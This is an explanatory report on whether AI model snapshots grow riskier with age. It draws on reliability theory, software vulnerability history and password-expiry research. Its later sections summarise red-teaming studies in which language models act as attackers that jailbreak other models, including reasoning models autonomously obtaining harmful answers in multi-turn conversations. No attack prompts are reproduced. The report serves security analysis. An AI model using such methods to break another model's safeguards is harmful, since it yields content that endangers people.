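# Retiring AI models on a schedule: whether older models become less secure

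## What stays fixed in an old model and what changes around it

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell online access to large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents. They release new models several times a year and withdraw old ones. A model is *deprecated* when its provider announces the withdrawal in advance, usually with a date and a replacement, and *retired* when the provider stops serving it and requests to it fail. Safety is one of the reasons providers give. OpenAI says in *Deprecations*, its list of withdrawn models, that it retires older models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones. That reasoning assumes that an old model is riskier than a new one and suggests that the risk grows the longer a model stays in service.

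A retailer might ask whether its customer-service agent is easier to attack now than when it went live eighteen months ago, in mid-2025. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and can pay refunds up to a limit. It runs on one dated version of a model, and nobody at the retailer has changed the model, its instructions or the refund limit since then. An attacker might be a customer seeking a refund for an order that never existed, or a stranger seeking someone else's address.

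### The frozen part

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, its *weights*, and a procedure for computing with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the strengths of the connections in a neural network, which training adjusts repeatedly. One stage of training is *safety training*, in which the developer trains the model on additional data to make it safer, for instance so that it refuses harmful requests. The effects are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse.

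A *snapshot* is one version of a model whose weights no longer change. An *alias* is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, `gpt-5.6` is an alias for `gpt-5.6-sol`. Anthropic used to include a date in the names of its snapshots and use shorter, undated names as aliases. Since its 4.6 generation, undated names have referred to fixed snapshots, and Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that they are still aliases. Anthropic typically pointed the older aliases to a new snapshot within a week of its release, and it advised customers to name a specific version in production. A company that ignored such advice may be running a much newer model than it thinks, but the retailer in this report named its snapshot.

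A model with fixed weights computes the same probabilities for every possible reply on its last day of service as on its first, given the same input and settings. A set of attack prompts from 2025 should therefore succeed about as often in 2026, with some variation because the system picks each word partly at random. Likewise, a jailbreak that somebody discovers in 2026 would have worked in 2025 if anyone had thought of it. If an agent that uses the model has become easier to attack, the cause is something other than the weights.

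Much of the system lies outside the model's weights. Software routes the customer's message to the model and turns the model's probabilities into text. Often a *guardrail*, a separate classifier, screens what goes in or comes out. Anthropic does not alter the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but it changes the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them. It says these updates are the most likely cause when a stable model starts to behave differently. The provider may therefore have changed part of the system even if the retailer has not.

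### Five things that age

An old model's weights stay fixed while attackers build better tools and share what works. From early 2023 to 2024, the website JailbreakChat collected general-purpose jailbreaks and ranked them by user votes. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used archived copies of the site in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* to track how jailbreaks spread. They also point out that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so the safety training of deployed models often trails the latest jailbreaks by months or more. A snapshot is never retrained, so its lag can only grow.

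An exploit shared among users may not work on a particular model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that, of 3,212 prompts, only 151 (4.7%) worked at least nine times in ten on all twelve models tested. Another 215 worked no more than one time in ten on any of them. When a prompt reliably broke one model, it reliably broke a second model trained by the same recipe in about 61% of cases. This rate fell most when the two had different base models (the models before later training). An old snapshot is therefore most exposed to exploits found on that snapshot or its close relatives, and long public use gives people time to find some.

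Attackers also do not always adopt more complex methods over time. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that the jailbreaks ordinary users write had stayed at roughly the same level of complexity, not much above that of normal conversation. Determined specialists may behave quite differently.

The inputs also change, even without an attacker. The retailer may start selling in another country, or customers may start sending AI agents to complain for them. The developer tested the snapshot on the kinds of messages customers were sending at the time, and nobody has checked how it handles the new ones.

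A model's knowledge starts to go out of date before the model is released. Its *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, the training data for Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran to July 2025, but the model's knowledge is most reliable only up to January 2025. The snapshot is dated late September 2025, so its most reliable knowledge was already about eight months old by then. After eighteen months of service, the gap would be more than two years. These dates are approximate. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found several partial cutoffs within a single model, and the dates that providers declare can differ from the measured ones by months or even years.

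This gap between what a fixed model learned and the conditions it now works in is called *staleness*, and it has measurable effects. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) cites Daily Oracle, a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that generates questions from each day's news. Models' accuracy fell substantially between 2020 and 2024, and it fell faster after their knowledge cutoffs. The decline persisted even when the models could look up documents. A wrong answer about the news is not usually a security failure, but it becomes one when the missing fact is that a piece of software has a known vulnerability or that a certain kind of message is a new fraud.

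Guardrails can become less effective as they age. Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data and did not retrain it. Its *false-negative rate*, the share of harmful inputs it missed, rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. But a guardrail is separate from the model, and its owner can retrain it far more often. A guardrail run by the provider may therefore be much newer than the snapshot behind it, while one that the retailer installed in 2025 and never updated is as old as the snapshot.

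Finally, the software that serves the model ages like any other software. In February 2026 the National Vulnerability Database recorded a flaw in vLLM, a program for running language models, that could let an attacker execute code on the server (*CVE-2026-22778*). A *CVE* is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The flaw affected versions from 0.8.3 until 0.14.1, which fixed it. Red Hat rates the flaw critical in its own *CVE-2026-22778* entry and lists several of its AI products as affected.

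More such flaws are likely. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) reports 15 vulnerabilities in vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, found with a testing tool called GRIEF. The programs' developers confirmed ten. Some of the failures let one user's request silently corrupt another user's output.

The provider is responsible for patching this software if the retailer rents its model, but a retailer that runs an *open-weight model*, which anybody can download, has to do this itself. Patching doesn't change the model's weights, and a new model on an unpatched server would be just as exposed as the old one.

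### Changed inputs and changed answers

*Drift* means change over time in the inputs a model receives or in the correct answers to them. Let *x* be an input, such as a message to the agent, and *y* its correct label, such as "harmless" or "attack". The first kind of drift is a change in p(x), how often each input occurs, and the second is a change in p(y|x), the probability that the label *y* is correct for the input *x*.

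In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the probability of each label given an input, p(y|x), stays the same. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives the condition for two situations A and B as P_A(X) ≠ P_B(X) and P_A(Y|X) = P_B(Y|X). New jailbreaks are an example in security. Piet and colleagues assume that the label of a given prompt never changes, so a prompt that counts as an attack in December would also have counted as one in February, even though nobody was sending it then.

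In *concept drift*, p(y|x) changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in joint guidance with American and other allied agencies, gives the example of a merger. Someone from the other firm who opens the customer files is an intruder before the merger but a colleague doing their job afterwards. The pattern of access can be identical in both cases, so a monitoring system that learned to flag it before the merger will raise an alarm over normal work.

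Security researchers use these terms loosely. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) gives both definitions and a third for changes in p(y), such as a rise in the share of software that is malicious. It then follows the field's custom of calling all three "concept drift", because in practice it is very hard to tell how much error each change causes. *ADAPT* (2025), on malware detection, does the same. A security study of "concept drift" may well be a study of changed inputs.

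Covariate shift and concept drift need different remedies. To handle covariate shift, a guardrail needs newer examples, which can still be labelled by the old rule. Concept drift changes the right answers, so someone has to supply the new ones. If the retailer merges with a competitor, for example, no provider's next snapshot will have that fact in its weights, so replacing the model won't fix the error.

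### Three meanings of "riskier"

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so calling an old model "riskier" than it was can mean at least three things. A(m, t) is the *attack success rate* on model *m* at date *t*, meaning the share of harmful test requests for which the attacks available at that date obtain a harmful answer. H(m, t) is the average damage when an attack succeeds. The expected damage per attempt is very roughly A × H.

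- The snapshot is easier to break in absolute terms if A(old, now) is greater than A(old, at launch).
- It is easier to break than its replacement if A(old, now) is greater than A(new, now).
- It is more harmful once broken if H(old, now) is greater than H(old, at launch).

An old model can become easier to break and still be more secure than its replacement. Suppose, using invented figures, that attacks on the retailer's old snapshot succeeded on 10 of 100 test requests at launch and succeed on 20 today, while attacks on the replacement succeed on 25. Switching would make the retailer less secure. If the old snapshot's figure had stayed at 10 and the replacement's were only 5, the retailer would have a good reason to switch even though the old snapshot had become no easier to break.

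Comparisons of older and newer models give mixed results. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, succeeded less often over time, but skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent improvement from one version to the next, and results depended on the type of attack. One version of GPT-3.5 held up better against jailbreaks but did worse than the versions immediately before and after it in tests of misclassification and hallucination.

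The damage can change even if both success rates stay the same. If the retailer had raised the refund limit from $50 to $500 after a year, each successful fraud could cost ten times as much, even with the same model weights. A replacement model would have the same new limit. It might also be more capable, and jailbreaking a capable model does not necessarily make it less capable. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) concludes this from tests with 28 jailbreaks, most of them by experienced testers. If the retailer also lets the agent change delivery addresses because the new model is better, the expected damage may go up even if A falls by half.

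How much retiring an old model helps also depends on what attackers want. For those seeking forbidden information, the relevant measure is what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing technology already poses. The 2025 update estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. By that estimate, an eighteen-month-old closed snapshot probably has an equal that anyone can download, so retiring it would do little to stop these attackers. The retailer's case is different because its attackers want refunds and customer records, which they can't get from a downloaded model.

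### The two claims

One of the two claims behind retiring models on a schedule is that an unchanged model's security risk grows with age. This claim needs its own evidence. A fair test keeps the weights constant and varies the date of the attacks. Comparing an old model with a new one does not test the claim, however large the difference between them.

The other claim is that fixed dates are a good remedy. That could be wrong even if risk grows with age, because the retailer could instead patch the server, retrain the guardrail, lower the refund limit, or replace the model when it fails a test rather than on a set date. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners call degradation from drift natural and expected, and they want operators to update models regularly, but they let the interval depend on the system and its use.

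There is no agreed alternative to the calendar that would be a better trigger for retiring a model. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected questions from practitioners at workshops held by the US standards institute NIST, including how to detect when a model becomes stale. With a fixed date, no one has to answer that question, but the retailer has to change a working system on the provider's timetable and deal with any new faults the change introduces.

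## When replacing something by age makes it safer

Security teams already retire some products by date. When a manufacturer stops supporting a piece of software, they plan to remove it, because nobody will fix the flaws that people find in it from then on. Airia's *Why Deprecated AI Models Are a Security Vulnerability* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI models. Airia sells a product that warns companies about deprecated models, and its post cites no data, so it illustrates the argument without testing it. The argument runs as follows:

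1. A model contains flaws that nobody has found when it goes into service.
2. People keep finding them.
3. The provider fixes the flaws in models it supports, and stops when it deprecates a model.
4. A deprecated model therefore collects known flaws that nobody will fix, while its replacement does not have them.

### How far a model resembles unsupported software

Models contain undiscovered flaws, and people keep finding and sharing them. It is much less clear how quickly people find new flaws in any one snapshot, or whether that rate rises or falls as the snapshot ages.

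The comparison between AI models and software is weakest for fixes. A software patch changes the product that customers already have, but a model snapshot's weights don't change. If the provider trains a newer model to refuse a known jailbreak, the improvement arrives in a different snapshot. The retailer using the older snapshot would not have received that improvement even in the snapshot's first month of service.

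Providers can still block a known attack without changing a model's weights, for instance with a safety classifier. Airia's argument would hold if providers stopped doing this once they had deprecated a model. Airia says they do stop, but it names no provider and gives no example. If providers keep blocking attacks, announcing a deprecation doesn't make the model easier to attack, because the snapshot's weights were never updated before the announcement either.

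That moves the worry to an earlier date but doesn't remove it. An exploit that somebody finds in the second month stays usable unless a guardrail catches it. Airia also reasonably argues that a target that never changes is worth studying, because attackers can reuse one working attack on everyone who runs the same model. This is equally true of a popular snapshot that nobody has deprecated.

Retiring a model also differs from ending support for software. Old software can keep running long after its manufacturer stops supporting it, and this causes much of the danger. When a provider retires a hosted model, it switches the model off. Airia writes that exploits against deprecated models "remain viable indefinitely". This is true of an open-weight model that a company keeps on its own servers, but exploits against a hosted model work only until its retirement date.

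The replacement model will also have new flaws, and it may share some of the old model's flaws, as models trained the same way often do.

Even where known flaws accumulate, the risk may not grow in proportion to their number. A customer who wants a false refund needs only one jailbreak that works, so once a reliable one is circulating and no guardrail stops it, more jailbreaks add little risk. The retailer's risk might then jump within a week and stay level afterwards, rather than rise steadily with age. Whether it makes sense to replace something by age depends on how its risk changes as it ages, and reliability engineers have a standard way to work out how.

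### The best age for a replacement

In the *age-replacement model* of reliability theory, an engineer replaces a part when it fails or when it reaches age T, whichever comes first. A planned replacement costs c_p, and a failure costs a larger amount, c_f, because it also causes damage and requires a hurried repair.

F(t) is the probability that a part has failed by age t, and R(t) = 1 − F(t) is the probability that it has survived. The *failure rate* h(t) is the chance per month that a part fails at age t, given that it has lasted until then.

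Each part costs c_p if it survives to age T and c_f if it doesn't, so its expected cost is c_p R(T) + c_f F(T). Its expected time in service is the integral of R from 0 to T. In the long run, the average cost per month is the first quantity divided by the second:

C(T) = [c_p R(T) + c_f F(T)] / ∫₀ᵀ R(t) dt

If T is very small, the engineer throws away parts that still work well. If T is very large, most parts fail before their turn comes. To find the best T, set the derivative of C to zero and rearrange:

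h(T) ∫₀ᵀ R(t) dt − F(T) = c_p / (c_f − c_p)

At that age, the expected extra cost of running the part a little longer, h(T) × (c_f − c_p) per month, has risen to the policy's average monthly cost. Replacing the part before then costs more than waiting.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the retailer spends $10,000 on testing when it makes a planned move to a new snapshot, and that a serious breach followed by a hurried move costs it $50,000. Then c_f = 5c_p, and the right-hand side of the equation is 1/4. Suppose also that the time until a breach follows a *Weibull distribution*, which engineers often use to model lifetimes. The distribution has a scale, in months, and a shape. The failure rate rises over time if the shape is above 1, stays constant if it is 1, and falls if it is below 1.

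With shape 2 and scale 12 months, R(t) = exp(−(t/12)²) and h(t) = t/72, so the failure rate starts at zero and rises linearly. The best replacement age is 6.1 months, and about 23% of snapshots would be breached before then. The retailer would pay about $3,400 a month on average, compared with $4,700 if it replaced snapshots only after a breach.

The best age depends heavily on the costs. If a breach cost only twice as much as a planned move, the best age would be about 13 months, and the saving over waiting would shrink to about 3%. Customers' costs differ, so a provider that sets one retirement date can't choose the best age for all of them.

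The shape of the curve matters even more. In the following figures, only the shape changes; the scale stays at 12 months, and a breach still costs five times as much as a planned move.

| Failure rate | Cost per month if the retailer waits for a breach | Cost per month if it also replaces at six months |
|---|---|---|
| Rising (shape 2) | $4,700 | $3,400 |
| Constant (shape 1) | $4,200 | $5,500 |
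| Falling (shape 0.5) | $2,100 | $8,000 |

With a constant failure rate, the left-hand side of the equation is zero at every age, so no finite T solves it. An old snapshot that hasn't failed is as likely to fail as a new one, so the retailer gains nothing from the $10,000 it spends on each move. If the failure rate falls with age, scheduled replacement is harmful, because each move replaces a snapshot that has survived its riskiest early months with one that is just starting them.

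Even if the failure rate rises with age, it may not rise enough to justify replacing snapshots early. With these costs, it has to end up more than 25% above the average rate at which snapshots would fail if the retailer never replaced one early. A rate that rises slowly and then levels off may never reach that threshold.

Nobody appears to have measured this curve for AI models. Measuring it would require records of many snapshots in service, including those that never had a serious breach, with the date of each breach and the snapshot's age at the time. The six-month figure above therefore comes from invented numbers and isn't a recommendation.

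Another difficulty in applying the model is that it ties the failure rate to the part's own age, while many threats to a language model depend on the calendar date. When attackers get better tools, they can use them on every model, including new ones. The retailer's failure rate can be written as a(t) + b(d), where t is the snapshot's time in service and d is today's date. Replacing the snapshot resets t to zero but doesn't change d. The term a(t) covers exploits found on this particular snapshot and its ageing knowledge, and b(d) covers general improvements in attack methods. If only b is rising, the retailer is right to worry, but its snapshot's age is no reason to switch. Switching would help only if the new model resisted attacks better for some other reason.

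The model also depends on each new part behaving as the old one did when it was new. A new snapshot is a different product with its own failure curve, and the retailer knows less about it than about the old one.

### Whether old software is safer

Software has much longer records than language models do, and several researchers have used them to study whether a program becomes safer as it ages. They usually take one release and count how many of its original flaws are reported in each later period. If reports slow down while people search as hard as before, there are probably fewer flaws left to find.

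In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla found little evidence that looking for security flaws is worthwhile. He used published flaws listed in a NIST index as of May 2003 and concentrated on four operating systems (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0), which together had 307 recorded flaws. None of the four showed a significant trend in the rate at which flaws were found, and the fitted line for Windows NT sloped slightly upwards. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

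Rescorla also fitted curves to all his data at once, although he knew this would exaggerate the decline, because recent programs had not existed long enough to have old flaws. Even so, the flaws ran out slowly. He gives their half-life as about 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 years in another. One of his fits is a Weibull distribution with shape 1.25 and scale 36.6 months, which describes how long a single flaw stays hidden. A shape above 1 would support replacement by age only if the curve described how often a system containing many flaws is breached, which is what the age-replacement formula requires.

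Ozment and Schechter reached a different conclusion with better data in *Milk or Wine* (2006). The index Rescorla used often left out old versions of a program, which made flaws look younger than they were. Ozment and Schechter used the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security, to trace each flaw to the release that introduced it. They covered 7.5 years and fifteen releases, starting with version 2.3 in May 1998.

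Of the 140 flaws that people reported in that time, 87 (62%) were already present in version 2.3. This was roughly in proportion to the amount of old code, as at least 61% of the lines in the last release had not changed since version 2.3. People reported 58 of the old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. In the best-fitting model, the rate fell from 0.051 a day at the start (one flaw every 20 days) to 0.024 a day at the end (one every 42 days). The model also implied that about a third of the old flaws were still undiscovered.

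Old code got safer, but slowly. Half of the old flaws that people eventually reported took at least 2.6 years to be found. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had estimated a faster decline from less data, and Ozment later added a note telling readers to use the newer results. Neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter could measure how hard people were searching, so part of the decline could have come from searchers moving on to something else.

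*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, a later paper by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extends the OpenBSD record to 2020 and adds the Firefox browser. It covers 263 flaws in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox. In both programs, the number of flaws per line of code fell over successive releases as developers fixed what people had found. But the flaw density of the code that was new in each release rose and fell with no clear trend, and Shi and colleagues conclude that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. The most recent releases may also look better than they are, because people have had less time to find their flaws.

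OpenBSD became safer with age because its developers repaired each flaw after somebody reported it, but nobody repairs a snapshot's weights. A company that had installed version 2.3 in 1998 and never updated it would have been running a system with 87 publicly known flaws by late 2005, even though the reports were slowing down. Unpatched copies therefore became less safe over the same period in which patched ones improved. A snapshot is more like an unpatched copy, except where a guardrail serves as a patch.

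The period just after a release also matters for replacement. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) studied 700 releases of 38 popular programs, using flaws that became public between 1999 and early 2008. It compared the time from release to the first exploitable flaw with the time from the first flaw to the second. If people found flaws at a constant rate, the first wait would be longer about half the time. It was longer in 431 releases (62%), and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. Clark and colleagues call the wait before the first flaw the *honeymoon*. Its median length was 110 days, and it ranged from one day to more than three years.

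The new releases were not better made, since 77% of the first flaws found in them also affected earlier versions. Clark and colleagues think that attackers need time to become familiar with a program, and that a release containing a lot of reused code gives them a head start. Consistent with this, the honeymoon ratio was nearly twice as high when the first flaw was new to that release as when it was inherited. Some releases had no honeymoon. Windows 7, for example, was vulnerable on the day it came out to several viruses written for Windows XP.

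Whether Windows Vista looks safer than its predecessor, XP, depends on which year of XP it is compared with. People found 28 flaws in XP during its first year and 119 in a year when it was six years old. They found 66 in the newly released Vista that same year, fewer than in the aging XP but more than twice as many as in XP's first year. The counts don't show how much of this was due to the software and how much to people searching harder.

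The honeymoon and the slow decline in OpenBSD are compatible because they concern different parts of a program's life. The rate at which flaws are discovered may rise for some months while attackers learn the program, then fall over the following years as developers patch the flaws. Rescorla noticed a hint of the early rise in his data too. Only the early rise is likely to apply to a language model, since the later decline depends on patches.

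If models do have honeymoons, the retailer would gain some time with each new snapshot, and more when the new model differed substantially from the old one. But this protection would depend on attackers being unfamiliar with the new model. If model honeymoons also lasted about 110 days, the retailer would have to switch at least three times a year to stay protected, and each switch would require testing and could introduce new faults.

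### Passwords, keys and unsupported devices

Organisations have long replaced passwords on a schedule, with mostly discouraging results. This made some sense when cracking a password took months, because a monthly change could replace it before the attacker finished. Scheduled changes were also supposed to lock out anyone who had obtained a password without the owner noticing.

Changing a password on a schedule does little to protect it against guessing. Suppose an attacker can try every possible password once in a year. If the user never changes the password, the attacker is certain to find it. If the user picks a new one at random halfway through the year, the attacker still has a 75% chance of success. If the changes divide the year into k equal periods, the chance is 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which is about 65% for monthly changes and stays above 63% however often the user changes the password.

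Real users don't choose new passwords at random. If they make small changes to the old one, an attacker who knows it has a good idea of where to look, even though expiry was supposed to shut that attacker out. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter tested this situation using data on more than 7,700 accounts. They developed a method of searching for each user's new password by starting from the expired one, and measured how hard the new one was to break. Their conclusion calls the merit of password expiration into question.

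NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) now forbid services that follow them from making users change passwords on a schedule. The services must still force a change if there is evidence that somebody has compromised the password.

The same guidelines do put time limits on login sessions. At the highest of their three assurance levels, users must log in again after no more than 12 hours, and NIST recommends ending a session after 15 minutes without activity. During a session, the user's device holds a secret that the service issued at login. Renewing it takes the user a few seconds, and the service generates the new one itself, so a thief who has the old secret can't work out the next. Operators replace cryptographic keys on a schedule for much the same reasons. A machine picks each new key at random, and keeping each key in use only briefly limits how much a thief can read if nobody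 notices the theft.

The rules for unsupported devices also contain deadlines, but these are triggered by the end of manufacturer support rather than by age. In February 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to deal with unsupported "edge devices", such as firewalls and routers that connect an organisation's network to the internet. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet issued with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that attackers working for foreign states use these devices to get into networks. A device counts as unsupported when its manufacturer has stopped monitoring it for defects and sending out patches. The order may therefore cover a fairly new router but not a much older one that still gets patches.

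CISA's deadlines are meant to ensure that agencies replace unsupported edge devices. Cybersecurity Dive reports that agencies have three months to tell CISA which of the devices on its list they use, and 12 months to decommission those whose support has ended by then. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* reports a final deadline of 18 months for all the devices agencies have identified. Where a supported version of the software exists, agencies must install it immediately unless this would disrupt critical functions. They can then keep the device, because the danger came from the lack of patches.

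Scheduled replacement works well for session secrets and keys because theft is hard to notice, replacing them takes little effort, and the new secret is unrelated to the old one. It works badly for passwords because people find the change annoying and choose something similar. Edge devices lose support on a publicly known date, so nobody has to guess the age at which to replace them.

If the retailer runs an open-weight model itself, it should replace the serving software when the developers stop patching it, but it can keep the same weights. It can't use the end of patching to decide when to replace a hosted snapshot, because the snapshot's weights never received patches.

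NIST's password rule also has an equivalent for models, which is to replace the snapshot when a test or an incident shows that it has become too easy to attack. This works only if the retailer finds out about the weakness. Fraudsters who have discovered a way to get small refunds could go unnoticed for months, and a scheduled change of model might cut them off, just as the end of a session cuts off a thief. This is probably the strongest argument for a fixed date, since it requires neither patches nor a known breach.

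But changing a model takes far more work than logging in again, and it can break an application that was working. The new model may also be vulnerable to the same attack, particularly if it was trained the same way, just as a new password offers little protection if a thief can predict it. The retailer could reduce this risk by switching to a model with a different base, though it would probably have more to retest.

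## Stronger attackers against an unchanged model

Retesting one snapshot every year with the latest attacks is slow, and the provider may retire the snapshot before the test is over. A quicker substitute is to attack the same model with weaker and stronger attackers at about the same time. This is possible because language models are now capable attackers. Researchers give one model a harmful goal and let it message another, read the replies and try again. If more capable models are better at this, an old snapshot faces a growing threat as new models come out.

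### The capability-gap study

Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models, with 29 targets from several model families. (*Red-teaming* means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. The requests came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests used to compare attacks. An attacker had up to 25 attempts at each request and succeeded if any attempt obtained a harmful answer.

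Panfilov and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. A score of 0.60 means that a model answered 60% of the questions correctly.

Attack success rose almost linearly with the attacker's score and dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attack success also correlated with scores on the social-science parts of the exam. Panfilov and colleagues want providers to measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are, because those abilities make a model a better attacker.

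They also conclude that human attackers, whose abilities stay roughly fixed, may become ineffective against future models, while better open-weight models increase the risk to systems already in service, which include the retailer's agent.

### The fitted curve

Panfilov and colleagues summarised the trend with a formula for the attack success rate on a fixed target:

logit(attack success rate) = k × gap + b

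gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The *logit* of a proportion p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It accounts for gains getting harder near the top of a scale. Raising an exam score from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the number of wrong answers, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.60 removes only a fifth of them. The first gain is about twice as large in logits.

The slope k determines how quickly attacks improve as the gap widens, and b sets the success rate when attacker and target have the same score. The median values were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

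Suppose the retailer's snapshot scores 0.60. If the attacker also scores 0.60, the gap is zero, so the logit of the success rate is −0.79, which corresponds to a success rate of 31%. If the attacker scores 0.80, the gap is 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98. The logit is then 1.73 × 0.98 − 0.79 = 0.91, which corresponds to a success rate of 71%. The table extends the calculation to a stronger attacker and to a replacement model that scores 0.80.

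| Attacker's score | Success against the old snapshot (0.60) | Success against the replacement (0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 31% | 8% |
| 0.80 | 71% | 31% |
| 0.90 | 91% | 65% |

On these figures, the retailer has a good reason to switch models once attackers reach 0.80, because switching cuts their success rate from 71% back to 31%. But when attackers reach 0.90, they succeed against the replacement 65% of the time, and the retailer needs another model. To keep the rate at 31%, it would have to upgrade as fast as attackers do.

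The benefit also comes from the replacement's higher score, not its newness. According to the curve, a small, cheap model released last week with a score of 0.60 would be just as exposed as the old snapshot. Against stronger attackers, a retirement date therefore helps only if customers move to a more capable model.

These percentages count a request as broken if any of up to 25 attempts succeeds. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 1.5% chance would produce the 31% figure, and about 5% would produce the 71% figure. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker can learn from each refusal. Still, limiting attempts might be a cheaper remedy than a new model. Under the same assumption, the 71% would fall to about 22% if the retailer cut off each attacker after five attempts, though an attacker with many accounts could get around the limit.

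The table's figures for attackers at 0.80 and 0.90 are extrapolations, because the study's attackers reached only about 0.62. The formula treats an attacker at 0.62 facing a target at 0.38 the same as an attacker at 0.80 facing a target at 0.60, because the gap is the same. The two cases may not be equivalent, since at the top of the scale the exam may no longer capture the differences that matter in an attack. Attackers with such scores do exist, however. DeepSeek reported 0.84 on MMLU-Pro for DeepSeek-R1, which it released as an open-weight model in January 2025.

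### Where the exam score misleads

Four early models from Meta's Llama family resisted attacks far better than the curve predicts. Heavy safety training probably explains this, and it apparently kept working against attackers much more capable than the models. A company that followed the usual advice to upgrade from one of these models to a more capable one might have ended up with a model that was easier to break, if the replacement had lighter safety training.

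The exceptions make it hard to treat an exam score as a measure of defence. A knowledgeable model is plausibly better at recognising a disguised request, but that helps only if the developer has trained it to refuse. Developers with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training. If so, part of the protection that appears to come from capability comes from that training, and a more capable model without it would be less secure than the curve predicts.

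The score is an imperfect measure of attackers too. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated, describes work by Li and colleagues in which models with only a billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) learned to jailbreak much larger ones. Models that small would do poorly on a hard exam. If somebody trains a small model specifically to attack, a snapshot can therefore face a more dangerous attacker without any advance in general capability.

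Attackers can also use more computing power. Howe, Mckenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that attack success increased smoothly with the computing power used, even against models that had been trained on attacks. In every model they studied, attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders did from extra training of this kind, although the researchers think that larger models trained this way might give defenders the advantage in the long run. If computing gets cheaper, the same budget buys a stronger attack on an old snapshot each year.

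Panfilov and colleagues tested four types of attack, and another type might produce a different curve. More importantly for retirement, they compared many targets at one time rather than retesting one snapshot over several years. Using an attacker's capability as a stand-in for the date leaves out other things that change with time. A real attacker in 2027 would also have two more years of published exploits to draw on, some of them found on the retailer's exact snapshot, so risk could rise faster than the curve implies. It could also rise more slowly, because the provider may have improved the guardrails around the snapshot.

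### Tests with newer attackers

Several researchers have since tested attackers stronger than those used to produce the curve. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, used four *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they reply. Each attacker received a short set of instructions and then, without further human help, held ten-turn conversations with nine target models, covering 70 harmful requests. Three judge models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) rated the answers from 0 to 5. Only a 5 counted as a success, and it required an answer detailed enough for a layperson to follow. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 were also targets, so they rated some of their own answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was also an attacker.

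The targets rarely gave maximally harmful answers when the researchers put the requests to them directly. DeepSeek-V3 did worst, giving such answers to about 4% of the requests. When the reasoning models attacked it, that rose to 90%. Its weights were the same in both conditions, so the difference came entirely from how the requests reached it.

Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 got a maximally harmful answer from at least one target on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on only 13%. Qwen3 235B is also a large reasoning model, but it often disclosed its plans to the target, and it sometimes became confused about its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. An attacker evidently needs to stick to the task as well as have general ability.

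Hagendorff and colleagues also report an overall success rate of 97%. This is the share of requests that at least one of the 36 pairings broke (68 of 70), not the success rate of a typical attacker against a typical target.

The results by target look much like the Llama exceptions. When the same four attackers made the same requests of each target, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a maximally harmful answer to 2.9% of them overall, Llama 3.1 70B to 33%, and DeepSeek-V3 to 90%. The more capable target was not always safer, since DeepSeek-V3 is both newer and more capable than Llama 3.1 70B.

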